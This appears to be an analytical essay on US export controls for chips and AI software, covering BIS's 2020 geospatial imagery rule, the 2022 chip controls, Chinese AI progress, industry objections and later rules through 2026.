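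Plurilateral controls avoid the veto and are a reasonable answer to both sides, but allies must still be persuaded to join. When Wolf spoke at conferences in allied countries, most attendees did not see a security reason for the new American controls on China, and many suspected a plan to help American companies. He summarised one view as "North Korea is a threat. China is a market." Others understood the controls and quietly welcomed them because their own companies gained an advantage over American ones. A unilateral control can therefore give an ally a reason not to join.

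### The October 2022 chip controls

In October 2022 BIS imposed unilateral controls meant to stop or delay China's development and production of advanced chips, chip-making equipment, supercomputers and computing hardware important for AI. BIS controlled listed products, restricted exports for certain end uses and to certain companies, and barred Americans from supporting some Chinese chip production without a licence. Many of the rules also applied to foreign-made goods.

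Japan and the Netherlands, the other main producers of chip-making equipment, followed in the summer of 2023 with their own controls on specific machines. But neither ally copied the American restrictions on end uses, on particular companies or on services by its own citizens.

Wolf expected the equipment controls shared with allies to be "quite effective" at delaying advanced chip production in China. He also thought the extraterritorial rules were working, because all chip production depends partly on equipment derived from American technology. He considered the restrictions imposed by the United States alone disruptive but "quickly becoming ineffective", because foreign companies could still supply unlisted items and services. He said this assessment was based on anecdotes and impressions, and he made it less than a year after the allied controls took effect, so it is at most weak evidence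 of how the two kinds of control compare.

The episode is strong evidence against waiting for a multilateral regime to agree, because the United States would have had no control in 2022 and probably none through Wassenaar afterwards. It is also fairly good evidence for the more modest claim that allies need to support a unilateral control before foreign suppliers adapt to it.

Congress has since considered the MATCH Act. According to *Roundup* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, the bill would give the US government 150 days to assess whether allies had adopted comparable controls on chip-making equipment and its servicing. If they had not, Commerce would have to extend American controls to equipment from those allies' companies. Under Section 1758, by contrast, a failure to persuade allies prompts Washington to reconsider its own control.

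The bill particularly affects ASML, the Dutch company that dominates the market for advanced lithography machines. Although the Dutch government had voluntarily adopted plurilateral controls, it was unwilling to let the United States set their scope. "The Netherlands will not have its policies dictated to it," the Dutch trade minister told parliament in November 2026.

### DeepSeek and the computing gap

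The progress of Chinese AI companies is the most common evidence that the chip controls failed. Cremean calls one of them, DeepSeek, an "ongoing case study" in whether AI export controls work, and argues that controls on AI hardware have limited benefits even when the government implements them efficiently. Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China's AI Labs* (November 2026) reported that DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot AI had gradually drawn closer to their American rivals. Experts told the outlet that tighter restrictions were limiting chip supply in the short term while giving Beijing more reason to develop its own chips.

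ITI's argument predicts that buyers will switch to comparable foreign products, and good Chinese models alone don't confirm it. Chinese companies may instead have made better use of fewer chips, or kept getting American ones. For a year, they could legally buy some chips that BIS didn't restrict until October 2023, when it greatly expanded its controls. They could also get smuggled chips and rent American computing power in overseas data centres, a loophole that BIS moved to close in November 2026. If Chinese chips had been comparable and plentiful, companies would have had much less reason to smuggle or rent American ones, so this looks more like weak enforcement than foreign availability.

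The longer-term argument about Chinese self-reliance is stronger. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, estimated the ratio of computing power installed in the United States to the total available to Chinese firms in 2030.

| US policy | China expands chip production slowly | China expands chip production quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Looser, with Chinese access through US cloud companies | 5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
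| Strict enforcement | 17 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

Strict enforcement produces the larger American lead in both columns. But opponents of controls argue that strict enforcement itself drives China to expand production. If they are right, the fair comparison is between strict enforcement with fast Chinese expansion and looser policy with slow expansion, and both give a ratio of 5 to 1. Strict enforcement would still give the United States a larger lead temporarily, since Rhodium Group estimates a ratio of 12 to 1 in 2027, against 7 to 1 under the looser policy. The United States would have gained a few years of greater advantage, but it would also have lost sales and strengthened China's chip industry.

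Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how much a temporary lead matters. Wessner (2026), in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, argues that controls can delay China but can't secure lasting American leadership, and recommends combining targeted restrictions with sustained investment in innovation. According to Rhodium Group, Anthropic and others who favour tighter controls think the next few years may be decisive because AI systems that build their own successors could give the leading country a lead that others can't close. If so, a control that works for only three years could be well worth imposing. If AI progress is more gradual, the lost revenue and the new foreign competitors matter more, and ITI's objection to acting alone is much stronger.

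## What BIS controlled and what it left alone

BIS imposed one export control aimed explicitly at AI software in the nearly four years between asking the public about AI and restricting advanced chips in October 2022. The control covered a type of tool for analysing satellite images.

### The rules planned in December 2019

Reuters gave companies their first real indication of what BIS intended. Alper (2019), in *U.S. initial crackdown on advanced tech exports appears more restrained than feared*, described an internal status update listing five rules, on refrigerators for quantum computers, 3-D printing for explosives, a transistor design for advanced chips, chemicals used to make the nerve agent Novichok, and single-use chambers for chemical reactions. Commerce planned to propose all five to international bodies before they took effect, a process that would probably last until at least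 mid-2021. Wolf, the former Commerce official, had seen only the titles, but he thought they should reassure companies that had feared controls on "broad categories of widely available technologies".

A source told Alper that a sixth rule, on AI, would take effect in the United States without a comment period. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS to Propose First Set of Emerging Tech Controls in Six Areas* (2019) reports that at a forum in Brussels on 13 December, Matt Borman, a senior BIS official, had already named AI as one of six areas for new controls. Borman encouraged companies to comment on the proposals once BIS published them. Alper's source was right about the AI rule, and companies could comment on it only after it was in force.

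### The geospatial software rule

The AI rule, Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020), took effect on 6 January 2020. It covered geospatial imagery software "specially designed" for training a deep convolutional neural network, a type of AI model often used to recognise images. A program fell under the rule only if it did all of the following:

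- gave the user a graphical interface for picking out objects, such as vehicles or houses, in images or point clouds (sets of data points with coordinates), in order to collect examples with and without the object of interest;
- adjusted the examples of the object to reduce differences in scale, colour and rotation;
- trained the network on the examples to detect the object;
- used the trained network to find the object in geospatial images by matching its rotational pattern.

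Suppose an American company sells a tool for labelling satellite images. An analyst marks fishing boats in a few hundred photographs, and the tool standardises the marked examples, trains a network to detect boats, and saves the network as a file. The analyst then loads the file into a different program to search new photographs. The tool meets the first three criteria but not the fourth, so this rule does not require a licence to export it. If the company adds a function that searches new photographs in the way the fourth criterion describes, it needs a licence to export the tool to any country except Canada.

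That made the control fairly easy to avoid. A foreign military could have bought the labelling tool and written the search program itself. The rule applied only to software for training networks, so it also didn't cover a finished program that finds missile launchers but can't be trained on anything else.

Companies whose products did meet the criteria faced a strict control. BIS reviewed applications case by case, and the only licence exception was for certain exports to or by the US government. Wolf, Emme and Monjay pointed out in *A Look At New Limits on Geospatial Imagery Software Exports* that the deemed export rule applied to source code, so an employer would need a licence to release the code to a non-Canadian engineer on a work visa, even if that engineer had written it.

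BIS didn't define several of the terms in its four criteria. Wolf and his co-authors wondered whether "geospatial" covered only images from satellites and surveillance aircraft, or also laser scans from cars, footage from security cameras on buildings and phone videos with location data. If matching "rotational patterns" meant recognising an object from different angles, many ordinary image-recognition programs might do it.

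Industry representatives made similar complaints in Export Compliance Daily's *Commerce's Export Control on AI Software Causing Confusion, Industry Says* (2020). Ken Montgomery of the Computing Technology Industry Association added that industry, universities and governments worldwide could build this kind of software. If he was right, the rule had the weakness ITI and others had warned about in 2019, even though it covered much less than "computer vision". BIS also didn't explain which security problem made the control urgent, although ITI had asked it to define the objective of any new control.

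### Why BIS used a temporary control

BIS issued the rule under the 0Y521 series, its temporary category for unlisted items that may give the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage or that BIS wants to control for foreign policy reasons. It classified the software as 0D521, where "D" stands for software. A 0Y521 control lasts one year. BIS can extend it twice, by one year each time, if the government has proposed a matching control to the relevant multilateral regime.

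BIS could have used Section 1758 instead, since both authorities cover emerging technologies. Wolf and colleagues did not know why it hadn't, but suspected that officials wanted an immediate control and that Section 1758 would have required them to publish a proposal and take comments first. This fits what Alper's source said about the missing comment period.

They also noted that officials usually find candidates for 0Y521 controls when a company asks the government to classify a new product. That might explain why the criteria read like a description of one product. Barbara Ryan, an adviser to the World Geospatial Industry Council, told Export Compliance Daily that the rule was so specific that she wondered, "Who do they want to target?"

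BIS later did not distinguish strictly between the two authorities. When it extended the control for the second time, in its *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022), it called its actions "consistent with" Section 1758. When Congress's advisers asked about its progress, it also counted the software among the emerging technologies it had controlled.

### How the control ended

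The US government proposed the control to the Wassenaar Arrangement within the first year. Because of the pandemic, Wassenaar did not formally meet in 2020 and had too little time to discuss the proposal in 2021. BIS extended the control twice, until 6 January 2023. Wassenaar's members met again in December 2022, but the House Foreign Affairs Committee reported that they agreed on "little more than a few grammatical changes".

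The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could have kept the control beyond three years only if its Under Secretary had found an extension to be in the national interest and BIS had published that finding. BIS's table of 0Y521 items still gives 6 January 2023 as the date the software becomes EAR99, the label for items that BIS regulates but does not list. The table also still includes an epoxy whose temporary classification was due to end in 2016, so an item's presence there doesn't mean its control is in force. The first American control explicitly on a type of AI software therefore appears to have lapsed after three years without any ally adopting it through Wassenaar.

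Borman still considered the rule a good model in February 2023, when he cited it as an example of controlling a "slice" of a technology rather than a broad range of AI items, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Industry Officials, Advocates Warn BIS Against BCI Tech Export Controls* (2023).

### What Section 1758 produced

BIS did use Section 1758 for other technologies. In June 2020 it controlled 24 items related to chemical and biological weapons, pathogens and toxins, according to Rafaelof's *Unfinished Business* (2021). In October 2020 it controlled six more technologies, including forensic hacking tools, surveillance software, sub-orbital craft and chip-making technology, according to EMSNow's *U.S. Commerce Department Implements Multilateral Controls on Six Emerging Technologies*.

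In August 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added controls on two semiconductor materials, a combustion technology for gas turbines, and software for designing chips with gate-all-around transistors, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Controls Established on Four Emerging and Foundational Technologies*. BIS had already been working on a rule about those transistors in December 2019. In 2024 it added controls on quantum computers, aerospace technology and chip production, which several partner countries matched.

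None of these rules created a general entry for AI or machine learning. In October 2024, Export Compliance Daily's *Potential US Export Controls on AI Could Cause Problems, Think Tank Says* reported that the government "hasn't yet imposed AI controls". This fairly described how BIS had treated AI software in general, but it overlooked the geospatial rule and the chip controls.

BIS asked for more information about at least one other category from its 2018 notice, brain-computer interfaces. In its *Request for Comments Concerning the Imposition of Export Controls on Certain Brain-Computer* (2021), BIS summarised about 13 earlier comments on the technology and asked the public new questions. Almost three years after its first request, BIS was still deciding whether the technology needed a control.

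### Congress's complaint about the pace

Senators criticized the Commerce Department before it issued the first rule. Republican Tom Cotton told Reuters in December 2019 that he was disappointed by a "lack of political will" at the department, and Democratic leader Chuck Schumer urged it to move faster.

Rafaelof developed the criticism in June 2021, in her report for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. She concluded that Commerce had "failed to carry out its responsibilities". More than two years after its 2018 notice, BIS had not finalised a list of emerging technologies. In 2018 it had also assigned an advisory committee to help identify them, but the committee didn't meet under its new mandate until May 2020.

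Rafaelof's most concrete argument was that the missing designations left gaps in CFIUS's screening of foreign investments. She cited CSET's finding that American AI start-ups attracted just over $17 billion in foreign investment in 2019 and 2020. A clear definition of the important AI technologies would probably have forced some of those investors to file with CFIUS. The gaps in screening were a real drawback of leaving AI off the list, though a broad definition would also have caught many harmless deals.

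Commerce told Reuters that it had published four rules on emerging technologies and that more were pending, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US agency not doing its job to halt tech to China’s military* (2021). In September 2021, Jeremy Pelter of BIS told the commission that BIS would add each technology to the existing Commerce Control List rather than create a separate list (*Prepared Statement of Jeremy Pelter*, 2021). BIS had identified 37 emerging technologies, and multilateral regimes controlled all but one, which must have been the geospatial software.

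Pelter, then BIS's acting head, defended the agency's preference for multilateral controls with the same argument companies had made in 2019. He said that if the United States alone controlled a widely available technology, China would buy it elsewhere and "we will have gained nothing" (Export Compliance Daily, *BIS Can Look to Speed Up Emerging, Foundational Tech Effort*, 2021).

He also gave figures for the satellite controls that the Internet Association had cited as a warning. The United States began treating commercial spacecraft as munitions in 1999. Its share of global satellite manufacturing revenue fell from 63% in 1996–1998 to 41% in 2002–2005, and a BIS study attributed $588 million a year in lost foreign sales to the rules in 2003–2006. The fall in market share may have had other causes, and companies that disliked the rules supplied much of the evidence about lost sales. Even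 so, the figures make a stronger case for caution than the 2019 comments did.

The commissioners were not satisfied. Derek Scissors, an economist at the American Enterprise Institute, asked how many years Congress should have to wait for controls on foundational technologies while BIS sought agreement abroad. Pelter declined to give a timetable but said BIS could look for ways to move faster.

Estevez (2022), in *Statement of Alan F. Estevez*, told a Senate committee in July 2022 that BIS had imposed 38 controls and had stopped labelling technologies "emerging" or "foundational" because arguments over the two words had caused delays. The House Foreign Affairs Committee later criticised BIS for imposing "zero foundational technology controls". That was partly because BIS now called everything it identified a "Section 1758 technology".

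### Why BIS didn't control AI more broadly

BIS has not published a decision explaining why it left most AI software uncontrolled, so its reasons have to be inferred from its officials' general statements.

The three factors in Section 1758, particularly whether a technology was being developed abroad and whether a control would work, probably explain much of BIS's restraint. Pelter said that the United States was only one of many leading countries in many emerging fields, and that China was a near-peer competitor in many of them. AI software fits that description well. Cremean infers that agencies declined to impose substantial controls on AI software because many would have been ineffective, which matches what BIS officials said about unilateral controls generally.

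The difficulty of defining AI software also favored narrow controls. Pelter said that new controls needed specific technical parameters so that other countries could adopt them and companies could comply. In Export Compliance Daily's *BIS to 'Soon' Issue New Set of Emerging, Foundational Tech Controls* (2022), Borman said that identifying broad categories such as AI might not help BIS much, because it was trying to restrict "specific slices". Even a narrow control could be hard to define. In the geospatial rule, BIS wrote four cumulative criteria for one small slice, and specialists still couldn't tell which products it covered.

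Disagreement between agencies explains the delays better than it explains the lack of AI controls. Export Compliance Daily attributed some of the delay in 2019 to a lengthy interagency review, and Borman joked that officials had "optimistically" called their working groups "sprint groups". Estevez said that there was no consistent agreement within the government on how to apply the words "emerging" and "foundational". Neither official described a dispute about AI itself. Estevez also said that interagency reviews had often found existing controls sufficient, which suggests that officials sometimes agreed that new ones were unnecessary.

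The industry comments may have reinforced these views, but their influence is hard to separate from what BIS already thought. Before any company replied, BIS had said in its November 2018 notice that it was looking for specific technologies within the 14 categories. Congress had also told BIS to consider foreign availability and lost research, the subjects of the companies' strongest points. The brain-computer notice shows that BIS read the comments carefully enough to summarise them and took their concerns about unilateral controls seriously.

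BIS did more to restrict AI exports than its few control-list entries on AI suggest. It can send a company a letter requiring a licence for a particular transaction, even if the product isn't on any control list. Borman said in December 2019 that BIS had recently used this power on a "very advanced" AI export to a country of concern. BIS can also add foreign organisations to the Entity List, which restricts what American suppliers may sell them. By July 2022 the list included nearly 600 Chinese parties, some of them involved in AI. These measures let officials block a worrying buyer without defining AI, much as Microsoft had proposed in 2019.

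### The 2025 rule and ITI's letter

In January 2025 BIS issued its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which was far broader than any control it had imposed on AI under Section 1758. The rule covered advanced AI chips and the unpublished weights of some advanced models.

ITI had opposed the plan before BIS published it. On 20 December 2024 it joined four other trade associations in a letter to the White House, SIIA's *Proposed Export Controls on Advanced AI Chips and Compute Framework* (2024). The associations objected above all to reported caps on how much computing power American companies could sell to individual countries, including close trading partners. They expected that countries in Asia, Latin America and the Middle East would see the caps as an attempt to hold back their development and would turn to Chinese suppliers.

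The associations also doubted that the caps would work. Exporters would have to add up global sales, including those of their foreign competitors, to know whether a country had reached its limit. The associations thought BIS lacked the staff and money to run a worldwide licensing system. They also complained that the government planned to issue the rule without proper consultation and had classed it as "not economically significant", although the threshold for a significant rule was $200 million and the AI industry was worth many times that.

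In its 2024 letter, as in 2019, ITI accepted the government's security goals and warned that broad controls would weaken American companies. But the letter concentrated on competition from China, whereas commenters in 2019 had worried about losing sales to companies in any country without similar controls, including allies. The focus on China made it easier to present a commercial loss as a security problem, because a Chinese company that won the sale would also gain influence over another country's computing infrastructure.

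In a joint letter in 2024, ITI also did not repeat two of its earlier arguments. The associations that signed the letter did not call the technology established, and they described AI chips as "not just essential to national security but also to global economic growth". In 2019 ITI had used the word "essential" to argue for limits on what BIS could control. Now it joined the other associations in accepting that AI chips were essential to national security, and they argued about the design of the control instead. A joint letter is a compromise among its signatories, so it isn't a complete statement of ITI's views. But the concession was sensible, since few people could still have argued that advanced AI chips had no special importance to security.

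BIS reversed course on the rule in May 2025. According to Mondaq's *BIS Reverses Course on AI Diffusion Rule*, BIS also issued guidance warning that companies might need its authorisation to deal in some advanced Chinese chips, including Huawei's Ascend series. The associations had feared that American limits would send buyers to Chinese suppliers. The guidance partly addressed that problem by making the Chinese chips legally risky to use, without capping American sales.

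### The June 2026 action against Anthropic

Commerce still used export controls on AI models after the withdrawal of the 2025 rule. On 12 June 2026 it used them to force Anthropic, a leading American AI company, to withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on 1 July. An executive order issued in June had called for a voluntary framework that would give the government early access to top models, and it expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argued that the government had nevertheless created a licensing system in practice.

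In 2019, ITI and most other commenters worried about broad categories such as "neural networks". The control on two models was about as narrow as possible, but it kept a company's best products off the market for almost three weeks. That could easily hurt the company more than a broad rule on a technology it rarely exports.
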